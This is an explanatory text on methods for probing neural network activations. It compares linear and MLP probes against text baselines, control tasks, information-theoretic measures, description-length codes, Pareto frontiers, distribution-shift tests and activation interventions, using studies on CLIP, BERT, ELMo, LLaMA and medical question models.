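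### The same probe on the text alone

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* compared probes on CLIP's activations with probes on a bag of words, which records only how often each word occurs in the caption. The researchers trained the probes to identify the spatial relation in a caption, then tested them on captions with the relation changed, for example from "on" to "beneath". The score is the share of these changed captions where the probe identifies the new relation, minus the one in sixteen expected from guessing.

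| Input to the probe | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Bag of words | 0.359 | 0.218 |

At layer 2 the MLP scores 0.169 higher than the linear probe, but it does equally well on the bag of words (0.218), so the words in the caption are enough to account for its score. Activations at this depth are still close to the vectors for the input words, and the MLP may have been better than the linear probe at identifying which words the caption contained. The equal scores don't prove this, but they mean the MLP's lead is no reason to conclude that CLIP encodes spatial relations nonlinearly at this layer.

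A fair baseline uses the same kind of probe on both inputs. For colour words in the same experiment, the linear probe scored 0.292 on CLIP's last layer and 0.359 on the bag of words, which suggests that CLIP had lost information about colour. The MLP scored 0.319 on CLIP and 0.259 on the bag of words, which suggests the opposite. However, the MLP's low baseline may reflect poor fitting, because it did worse than the linear probe on the bag of words for both colours and relations, perhaps because it had fewer than 2,000 training captions.

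Researchers can sometimes construct data on which a text baseline can't beat chance. In the same study, probes had to distinguish captions such as "cat on mat" from versions with the two nouns swapped. Both versions contain the same words, so a bag-of-words baseline gets exactly 50% accuracy. A linear probe on CLIP's last layer reached 57.4%, with a 95% interval from 53.5% to 61.0%. Even this small advantage may not come from grammar, because CLIP may encode that a cat on a mat is more plausible than a mat on a cat.

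A baseline given only part of the text can show which part matters. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. At least one noun of the opposite number to the subject stood between the subject and the verb. Always guessing the more common answer was 66.9% accurate, a baseline given only the last token before the verb reached 84.7%, and the probe reached about 93%. The last token could therefore account for 18 of the probe's 26 points above the simplest guess. It was probably informative because it was often a noun of the opposite number to the subject, so the baseline could learn to predict the opposite of that noun's number. The remaining 8 points require information from earlier in the sentence.

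A text baseline that fails is less informative, because it may be unable to use the shortcut that the probe uses. In the retrieval study, logistic regression on weighted word counts scored only 0.356, so the choice of words barely revealed the kind of prompt. But Huq and colleagues had made each contradictory document by copying the document that contained the answer and changing the answer. The prompts with contradictions therefore contained two nearly identical documents, which a language model can compare but a classifier given only word counts cannot. The probe might have detected the repeated text instead of the contradiction.

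The researchers also translated the documents in 60 prompts into another language and back, and the probes still had an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.83. This shows that exact wording did not matter much, but two translated copies would still resemble each other, and the probes could be using that resemblance as a shortcut. Adding prompts with two similar documents that agree would test this directly.

### Untrained networks for whole prompts

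An untrained network keeps more of the input than a bag of words does, including word order. This control was useful in the Othello experiments, where replacing a linear probe with an MLP helped far more on the trained network than on an untrained one. Studies that follow a model through training can use their first checkpoint as nearly the same control. Wang and colleagues' first checkpoint came after a single training step, when the weights had barely moved from their random starting values. Their agreement probe reached 93% and overtook the last-token baseline after about 1,000 steps.

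A low score on an untrained network is harder to interpret when prompts are long. The network's attention weights are random, so information from a document hundreds of tokens earlier may reach the last token only as a small part of an average. A probe on the last token might therefore fail even at a task it could easily learn from the document itself. A gap between the trained and untrained networks would then show that training had brought the information to that token, but the trained network might have carried over only the document's words, with the probe computing the answer from them. A probe that reads all the tokens would make the comparison fairer.

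### When the control score falls below zero

Selectivity can also mislead when the control does worse than guessing. Some of Wang and colleagues' probes predicted numbers, such as how frequent a token is. Their score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Anything worse than that is negative.

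Since the training and test data for these tasks shared no tokens or sequences, the control probe's predictions were unrelated to the random test values. If such predictions have the right average, then

$$R^2 \approx -\frac{\text{Var}(\hat y)}{\text{Var}(y)}.$$

A control probe whose predictions have half the standard deviation of the true values scores about −0.25. It would score 0 only if it predicted the average every time, whatever the activations were.

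Subtracting a negative control score makes selectivity higher than the real score. For example, one task was to predict how strongly a token depends on the token two places before it. The best probe on Pythia-1B had an $R^2$ of 0.18, meaning it explained only 18% of the variation. With a control score of −0.25, its selectivity would be 0.43.

This can reverse the control's intended effect. A more flexible probe fits the random training values more closely, so its predictions on the test data usually vary more and its control score falls further. An MLP that memorises more than a linear probe could then appear more selective. Selectivity can also rise during a model's training while the real score stays the same. Wang and colleagues treat the steepest rise in selectivity as the moment a concept becomes readable, so they rightly also compared their results with the raw scores. Another remedy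 is to count negative control scores as zero.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a control's AUROC drops below 0.5. In the chain-of-thought study, Qwen's probe for questions about causes had an AUROC of 0.524, and its within-position control had 0.482. The difference, a selectivity of 0.042, is nearly twice the probe's 0.024 margin over chance. But the probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds, so even a selectivity of 0.042 is weak evidence that the probe found anything.

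## Measuring information instead of accuracy

Researchers can measure how many bits of information the activations hold about a property, rather than how often a probe predicts it correctly. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that this amount does not depend on the probe. Each probe gives only a lower bound on it, so researchers should use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is. On this view, when a linear probe and an MLP score differently, the weaker one gives a looser bound on the same quantity, and the two do not disagree about the network.

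### Every probe gives a lower bound

The uncertainty about a property $y$ is its entropy, $H(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. A label that is true half the time and false half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the activations reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(h;y) = H(y) - H(y\mid h).$$

Nobody can compute $H(y\mid h)$ directly, because it depends on the true probabilities $p(y\mid h)$. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q(y\mid h)$, and its expected cross-entropy loss on new data is

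$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y\mid h)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y\mid h)\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid h)}{q(y\mid h)}\right].$$

The first term on the right is $H(y\mid h)$. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least $H(y\mid h)$, and

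$$I(h;y) \ge H(y) - L(q).$$

Suppose a label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the held-out loss is 0.55 bits for a linear probe and 0.40 bits for an MLP. The linear probe's loss implies that the activations hold at least 0.45 bits about the label, and the MLP's loss raises that lower bound to 0.60. Both losses include $H(y\mid h)$, so it cancels out of the difference. The 0.15-bit gap is exactly how much larger the linear probe's KL divergence is, and it doesn't depend on how much information the activations hold.

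Most software reports the loss in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. $H(y)$ has to be the entropy of the actual labels, since assuming that the classes are equally common would count any imbalance between them as information in the activations. The bound holds for the expected loss, so a small test set can overstate the bound by chance, especially if the researcher also uses that test set to choose the probe.

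Two probes with identical predictions can also give very different bounds. Suppose both are right on 95% of a balanced test set. If one assigns a probability of 0.95 to every prediction, its average loss is 0.29 bits and its bound is 0.71 bits. If the other assigns 0.9999 to every prediction, each mistake has a loss of more than 13 bits, so its average loss is 0.66 bits and its bound is only 0.34 bits. Researchers can remove much of this difference by rescaling each probe's scores on validation data before computing the loss. Difference of means requires this step because it gives a direction but no probabilities.

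In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) studied which components of multilingual BERT's activations carry grammatical properties such as number and tense. They treated the probe with the highest bound as the best one. They also divided each bound by the label's entropy, which would turn the two bounds above into 45% and 60%. In an additional experiment, nonlinear probes did only modestly better than linear ones.

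The vision-language study *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses the same inequality to interpret its linear probes. The models in the study produce intermediate vectors while reasoning about an image and feed them back into themselves. In the baseline model, a linear probe predicted the answer with 69.1% accuracy from the state that produces the answer, but with only 32.5% accuracy from the vector fed back just before. The researchers conclude that the answer is decodable from the state but not from the vector. The inequality gives only a lower bound on information, so it can show that the state holds information about the answer but not that the vector lacks it. The 36.6-point gap is therefore a difference in what linear probes can read, and an MLP probe might have found more in the fed-back vector.

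### Activations hold no more than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues themselves raise a serious difficulty with measuring mutual information. A network computes its activations from the input text $x$, and by the data-processing inequality, no computation on $x$ can add information about $y$:

$$I(h;y) \le I(x;y).$$

If the network also gives every text different activations, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the text from the activations, so no information is lost and the two sides are equal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues assumed that BERT has this property, because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same vector.

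In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a similar claim for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. If the starting weights come from a continuous distribution and training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, then with probability one, any two different prompts give different final activations at the last token. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and rounding the weights or activations could in principle give two prompts the same final activations. But the researchers compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no pair for which this happened.

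Their theorem also holds before any training, so an untrained network preserves the prompt as well as a trained one does. Mutual information therefore cannot show what a network has learned. In the example above, if the text determines the label, the true mutual information is 1 bit for both trained and untrained networks, and a researcher could know this without training a probe.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept this conclusion. They write that probing with perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the activations. They suggest that researchers try to define what it means for a probe to extract the information easily, but do not propose a definition.

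### Control functions and control tasks

They do propose a baseline, which they call a control function. A control task changes the labels, whereas a control function $c$ keeps the labels and changes the activations. Their version identifies the word from its activations and replaces them with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

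$$G = I(h;y) - I(c(h);y) = H(y\mid c(h)) - H(y\mid h).$$

The data-processing inequality implies that the gain can't be negative. To estimate it, the researchers subtracted the loss of a probe on the activations from the loss of a probe on the fixed vectors. The fixed vectors came from fastText, a method that learns one vector per word. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table shows the part-of-speech results, in bits, for three of the eleven languages.

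| Language | Entropy of tags | Loss, BERT | Loss, fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimate was positive in only five languages. The negative values must come from imperfect probes, because the estimate equals the true gain plus the fastText probe's KL divergence minus the BERT probe's. In Turkish, the BERT probe's divergence was therefore at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. The positive values could also be too high or too low, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound. For labels of grammatical relations, which depend more on context, the estimate was positive in all eleven languages and was largest in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label entropy.

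Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compare the two kinds of control. They first defend the distinction, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had rejected, between activations that are rich in information and a probe that has learned the task. Rearranging the formula for the loss gives

$$L(q) = H(y) - I(h;y) + \text{KL},$$

so a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence. For two probes on the same activations, the mutual information is the same, so any difference in their expected loss comes from the second source.

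Zhu and Rudzicz then consider selectivity measured in bits, as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task. They show that its error as an estimate of mutual information, like the error of the estimated gain, is a difference between two KL divergences plus a constant. They conclude that the two criteria are equivalent.

This derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. That is false for the original control tasks, because activations that identify a word also determine its random tag. Li and colleagues also question the assumption. The mistake adds the same constant for every probe, so it doesn't change how selectivity ranks them. However, selectivity rises when a probe fits the random labels badly, so it can rank a linear probe above an MLP that has a lower loss on the real labels and therefore gives a tighter bound.

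The experiment provides little evidence that the criteria agree. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the Spearman correlation between selectivity in accuracy and gain in bits was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Correlations this low mean that the criteria rank probes almost independently. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated equally weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. The theory applies to selectivity and gain when both are in bits, but the paper does not report that correlation.

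### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the probe family part of the definition. For a family $\mathcal V$, they define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any member can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid h) = \inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y\mid h)\big].$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the reduction from the lowest loss possible without the activations:

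$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to y) = H_{\mathcal V}(y) - H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid h).$$

Every family $\mathcal V$ must include functions that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains all functions, usable information equals the mutual information.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, a reader could learn as much about the message's topic from the encrypted text as from the original, but a realistic reader can learn almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Decryption creates usable information, and the layers of a neural network can do the same by turning text into a form that a simple probe can use. Trained and untrained networks can therefore get different scores, as can two layers of the same network.

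With this definition, 0.45 and 0.60 bits estimate different quantities, the information that a linear function can use and the information that an MLP can use. If the MLP family contains every linear probe, it can use at least as much information. In the exclusive-or problem, a linear family can use 0 bits and an MLP can use 1. The results still differ, but the difference now reflects how the network stores the property.

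However, this interpretation applies to the best probe in each family, and researchers only have the ones they trained. Let $e$ be the amount by which a trained probe's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss in its family. Then

$$L_{\text{lin}} - L_{\text{MLP}} = \big(I_{\text{MLP}} - I_{\text{lin}}\big) + \big(e_{\text{lin}} - e_{\text{MLP}}\big).$$

If better regularisation lowers the linear probe's loss from 0.55 to 0.45 bits, at least 0.10 bits of the original 0.15-bit gap came from fitting the linear probe poorly. An MLP that overfits can even make the observed gap negative, although the true difference in usable information is never below zero. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, with a weaker guarantee for more complex families of probes.

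For two linear probes, the first bracket is zero. Logistic regression, LDA and difference of means all choose from the same family, so the amount of linearly usable information in the activations is the same for all three. Once their scores have been rescaled into probabilities, any remaining difference in expected loss comes from how the probes were fitted. This doesn't tell us which probe will do better on other data, because usable information depends on the distribution of examples.

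Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and say that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory. Someone who wants to know what information the next layer can extract with one weighted sum might choose linear probes. Someone building a monitor may prefer whatever family fits the monitor's compute budget. As the family grows towards all possible functions, usable information approaches mutual information, and the score again reflects the text more than the network.

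### Conditional probing

Conditional probing, which compares a probe on a layer and a baseline $B$ together with a probe on $B$ alone, estimates how much usable information the layer adds:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid B, h).$$

Subtracting the score of a probe on $B$ alone from that of a probe on $h$ alone can mislead when $B$ and $h$ contain different information. Hewitt and colleagues describe activations that encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so these activations would score worse than the input vectors, although they contain exactly the information the input vectors lack. Conditional probing counts that information.

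Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to RoBERTa, a twelve-layer language model. Ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the input vectors had faded, while the information the network had added from context remained. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

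The paper uses only linear probes, so it doesn't show whether conditioning would bring the results of linear and MLP probes closer together. It should when the MLP does better only because it recognises words more accurately from the activations, since $B$ gives both probes the word directly. But conditioning can also widen the gap, because a linear probe adds its score for $B$ to its score for $h$, while an MLP can also use combinations of the two, such as a word ending that means one thing after a noun and another after a verb.

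A larger probe family has at least as much usable information in total, but it can have less *conditional* usable information. Suppose a label depends on whether two signs in $B$ match, and the layer computes their product and stores it along a separate direction. A linear probe can get no information about the label from $B$ but all of it from the layer, so its gain is 1 bit. A sufficiently flexible MLP can already compute the label from $B$, so its gain is 0. Both results are correct, but the linear one is more useful here because it shows that the layer made the label linearly decodable.

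### Description length

Usable information doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs before it predicts well. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) makes the amount of data part of the measure. It models the probe as a Bayesian agent that starts with no knowledge of how activations relate to labels and updates its beliefs after each example. The information the agent can extract starts at zero and can then become negative. With very few examples, agents given BERT's activations predicted labels worse than agents that ignored them, because they overfitted. With unlimited data, under certain conditions, the extractable information approaches the usable information of the agent's probe family, or the mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution. Whether an MLP probe extracts more information than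 a linear probe can therefore depend on how many examples they are trained on.

Voita and Titov reduce the whole curve to one number. They imagine that Alice has the activations and labels of a dataset, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe, each label would take $-\log_2 q(y\mid h)$ bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message needs extra bits for him to learn it.

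The online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probe design, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until they reach the last example, $n = t_S$. The total length is

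$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 q_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid h_j),$$

where $q_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Every prediction is for labels the probe has not seen, and a probe that learns quickly saves bits early on.

Measuring information instead of accuracy can change how two probes compare. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 examples with two equally common classes, both probes need 1 bit per label to encode the first 100 labels.

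| Examples | Linear, bits per label | MLP, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 201–400 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Total length | 620 bits | 660 bits |

The linear probe has the shorter code, even though the MLP predicts better by the end. If another 1,000 examples take 0.55 bits each with the linear probe and 0.40 with the MLP, the totals become 1,170 and 1,060 bits, and the MLP's code is now shorter. The difference in description length depends on both how well each probe ends up predicting and how much data it needed to get there, so it can change sign as the dataset grows.

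*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) describes a related problem. If the activations leave some uncertainty about the labels, the code grows without limit as examples are added. The paper's remedy, surplus description length, fixes a target loss and counts only the bits above it. In the example, reaching 0.55 bits per label takes 70 surplus bits with the linear probe and 140 with the MLP. Reaching 0.40 takes 260 with the MLP, and the linear probe never reaches it. Researchers therefore have to decide how accurate the predictions must be before asking which probe needs fewer surplus bits to learn them.

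### What description length showed on ELMo

Voita and Titov used the online code on the part-of-speech data and random tags from Hewitt and Liang's experiments. The table shows their results for an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code, real | Code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
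| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. The probe needed many examples to learn the random tags, while the real tags followed patterns it could find early. On the first layer, the random tags took more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

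Subtracting one code length from the other would rank the second layer higher, for the same reason that selectivity does. Using only the code length for the real tags ranks the first layer higher, as conditional probing did.

Description length also distinguished ELMo from a copy with random weights above the word vectors. On another part-of-speech dataset, probes of the first layer had similar accuracy, 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but the codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits respectively.

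Voita and Titov repeated the first experiment with ten MLPs that had one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. On the word vectors, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags always had the longer code. For the first layer, the code for the real tags ranged from 87,000 to 96,000 bits, while the code for the random tags ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 bits. The paper describes code lengths as stable across settings, which is true for the real tags but less so for the random ones.

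This is evidence that MLPs of different sizes agree more closely when compared by description length than by accuracy. It doesn't show that linear and MLP probes agree, because none of the ten probes was linear. They would disagree about a property encoded as an exclusive-or, because a linear probe would still need about 1 bit per label, while an MLP could learn the rule and need almost none. Hewitt and colleagues point out that anyone using description length still has to choose a probe family.

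The online code never transmits the probe's weights, but its length depends on how the probe learns, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes. A poor learning rate lengthens the code, so probes need fair tuning here too. Voita and Titov estimate how much of the total length is due to the probe itself by subtracting the final probe's loss on all the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this idea by proving that the code's regret, its excess length, is an upper bound on a suitably defined description length for the trained network.

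Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which pays for the weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, Alice finds a distribution $\beta$ that fits the labels, and the length is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 q_\theta(y_i\mid h_i).$$

The two codes usually gave similar results. One exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code was shorter for ELMo's second layer than for the random network's (55,000 bits against 65,000), but the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's (56,800 against 54,300).

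Researchers still combine online codes with control tasks. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses both to study how Chronos, a model that forecasts time series, encodes frequencies. In that study, a selective probe should compress the real labels but do no better than a uniform code on the control labels. Voita and Titov's MLP did not meet this demanding standard on ELMo's first layer, where it compressed the random tags about tenfold because it could recognise the words.

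### Accuracy plotted against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the variational code depends on the prior, which a researcher could choose to favour one probe over another. They keep accuracy and complexity separate instead of adding them together. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a frontier on a plot of accuracy against complexity.

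They argue that neither accuracy nor complexity is enough alone. Choosing a probe only for its accuracy means measuring the text again, rather than the representation. Minimising complexity favours a one-hot vector, which has one component for each word in the vocabulary and contains nothing about context. This is because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, and a one-hot vector makes the identity as easy to read as possible.

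For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Neither measure can compare a linear probe with an MLP, so they also use one that works for any kind of probe. They shuffle the labels of individual examples, train the probe on them and record its accuracy on the training data. Unlike the held-out score on a control task, this training accuracy shows how much a probe can memorise even when every input is unique, so it would also work for whole prompts.

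The researchers trained 50 probes for each combination of language, task and activations, with up to five hidden layers, and counted a probe with no hidden layer as linear. For parts of speech and the labels of grammatical relations, probes that could memorise little were about as accurate as the most complex ones, and linear probes almost matched MLPs. The probes agreed because the tasks were easy. Looking up each word's usual tag was 86% accurate for English parts of speech.

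They then tried a harder task, finding the grammatical parent of every word in a sentence, and here accuracy did rise with complexity. They summarised each frontier by its hypervolume, the area beneath it. In English, BERT was clearly ahead with 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In Marathi, BERT scored slightly lower than fastText, 0.25 to 0.27. The researchers recommend showing the frontiers along with these numbers, because two frontiers that cross can have the same area.

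A linear probe dominates an MLP that memorises more and is no more accurate. If the MLP memorises more but is also more accurate, both can lie on the frontier, and *Pareto Probing* gives no reason to prefer either. The plot shows how much accuracy the extra capacity adds, but not whether the gain comes from reading a nonlinear code or from learning part of the task.

The complexity measure can also fail to distinguish between probes of current models. When there are fewer training prompts than components, an unregularised linear probe and a large MLP usually both reach the highest possible complexity, so they differ on the plot only in accuracy.

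## Testing rival probes on new data and by intervention

Two probes can have the same accuracy and description length but rely on different features. To tell them apart, a researcher can test them on data in which a suspected shortcut no longer predicts the labels. The researcher can also edit the activations to change each probe's prediction and check whether the network's output changes to match.

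### Data that removes a shortcut

A language model gives a higher probability to "The city of Paris is in France" than to "The city of Paris is in China", so a probe could separate true statements from false ones just by detecting how probable the text is. Adding "not" reverses this relationship. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to statements was 0.85 for statements about cities, but −0.63 when those statements contained "not". On negated statements, a probe that detects probability should therefore tend to score false statements above true ones, giving an AUROC below 0.5, while a probe that detects truth should still tend to score true statements higher.

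They also deliberately trained probes to detect probability, using nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes were accurate on statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", where truth and probability are correlated at 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative. A truth probe's transfer from cities to Spanish words is therefore weak evidence that it detects truth, because a probability probe could also succeed on the Spanish words.

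A probe's score may drop on new data because the probe used a shortcut, or because the new examples are harder for the network itself and its activations hold less information about the property. Training a second probe on the new data helps to separate these explanations. If the second probe does well where the first failed, the activations held the information and the first probe missed it.

### Medical answers in new styles and from new exams

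Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) varied one thing at a time in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet writing. The researchers asked four language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. They trained a logistic regression probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100, where its AUROC averaged 0.775.

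| What changed | Mean drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Exam collection, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Some of the drop between styles came from a lack of variety in the training data. A probe trained on an equal mix of all four styles, with the same number of questions, scored 0.061 higher on the three styles other than textbook prose. The result doesn't depend much on which model did the rewriting, since versions by Gemini 3 Flash gave a drop of 0.079.

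The large drop on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions, is harder to explain. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.559 compared with 0.561. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how the exam's writers construct wrong answers, but they inferred this by elimination and did not test it. The language models may also know fewer of the answers.

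The contrast between styles and exams is less clear than it looks in the table. For each style, the researchers reported the layer that scored best on that style's test set, but for new exams they used the layer chosen on textbook prose. Other rules for choosing the layer gave style drops of 0.080 to 0.160, the largest of which exceeds the drop on MMLU-medical.

Mishra and colleagues then compared three probes at the same layer. An MLP with 128 hidden units scored 0.037 higher than logistic regression on average, and their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. They conclude that the MLP adds nothing meaningful. But overlapping intervals don't show that two probes are equal, as they acknowledge, and a gain of 0.037 is larger than the drop between specialties. The gain doesn't show that the code is nonlinear either. The probes had 800 training examples,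 fewer than the number of components in the activations, and logistic regression was tried with only one penalty setting ($C=1$), so better fitting might have closed the gap.

The difference-of-means probe lost less than logistic regression when the style changed (0.075 compared with 0.095), and the loss was smaller in all four models. On clinical shorthand, the hardest style, its AUROC was 0.070 higher than logistic regression's. Mishra and colleagues blame the L2 penalty, which they think tied logistic regression too closely to textbook prose. It seems more likely that the penalty was too weak and let the probe fit peculiarities of the textbook versions, because a very strong penalty turns logistic regression into a difference-of-means probe. Trying several values of $C$ would show which explanation is right.

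A ranking of probes on the original data may therefore change on new data, as it also did in one of Bhandari and colleagues' six transfer tests. Thresholds can shift even more than rankings. For one of the medical models, the best threshold on the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles, so a probe that still ranks answers fairly well could misclassify many of them if its threshold stays fixed.

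### Adding, removing and swapping

Testing on new data can expose a shortcut, but it can't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. For that, a researcher changes the activations at one layer and lets the later layers run as usual. Let $w$ be a probe direction scaled to length 1. There are three common changes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adding:}\quad & h' = h + a\,w\\
\text{removing:}\quad & h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w\\
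\text{swapping:}\quad & h' = h + (w^\top h_s - w^\top h)\,w
\end{aligned}$$

Here $a$ is the multiple of $w$ that is added, and $h_s$ is the activation vector from another input. With $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, adding $2w$ gives $(5, 1)$, and removing the component along $w$ gives $(0, 1)$. Replacing that component with the one from $h_s = (-2, 4)$ gives $(-2, 1)$.

Adding a direction to $h$, often called steering, tests whether that direction can influence the output. Adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction will change the output in some way, so the test needs a random direction for comparison. Removing a direction tests whether the output depends on it. Researchers can also replace the value of $h$ along the direction with its value from another input. An advantage of this swap is that the network does produce the new value, although it may never produce it together with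 the rest of $h$. Researchers can swap the whole vector instead, but this changes every property that differs between the two inputs.

These formulas don't apply to MLP probes, which have no single direction. For those, researchers can use gradient descent, as in the first Othello experiments.

### Similar accuracy, different effects

Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between prompts to decide where to probe for truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled statements, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE". The effect was large at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. They chose the end of the statement for their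 probes because activations there could reflect the whole statement but did not yet encode the model's answer directly.

Next they added each probe direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The test statements were about Spanish words, and the probes had been trained on other topics, such as cities. An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change. An effect of 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the confidence it normally has in true ones, or the reverse.

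| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
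| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes had similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model, interventions using the difference of means had a much larger effect than those using logistic regression. In the 70B model the effects were far closer, and logistic regression's was slightly larger in some conditions.

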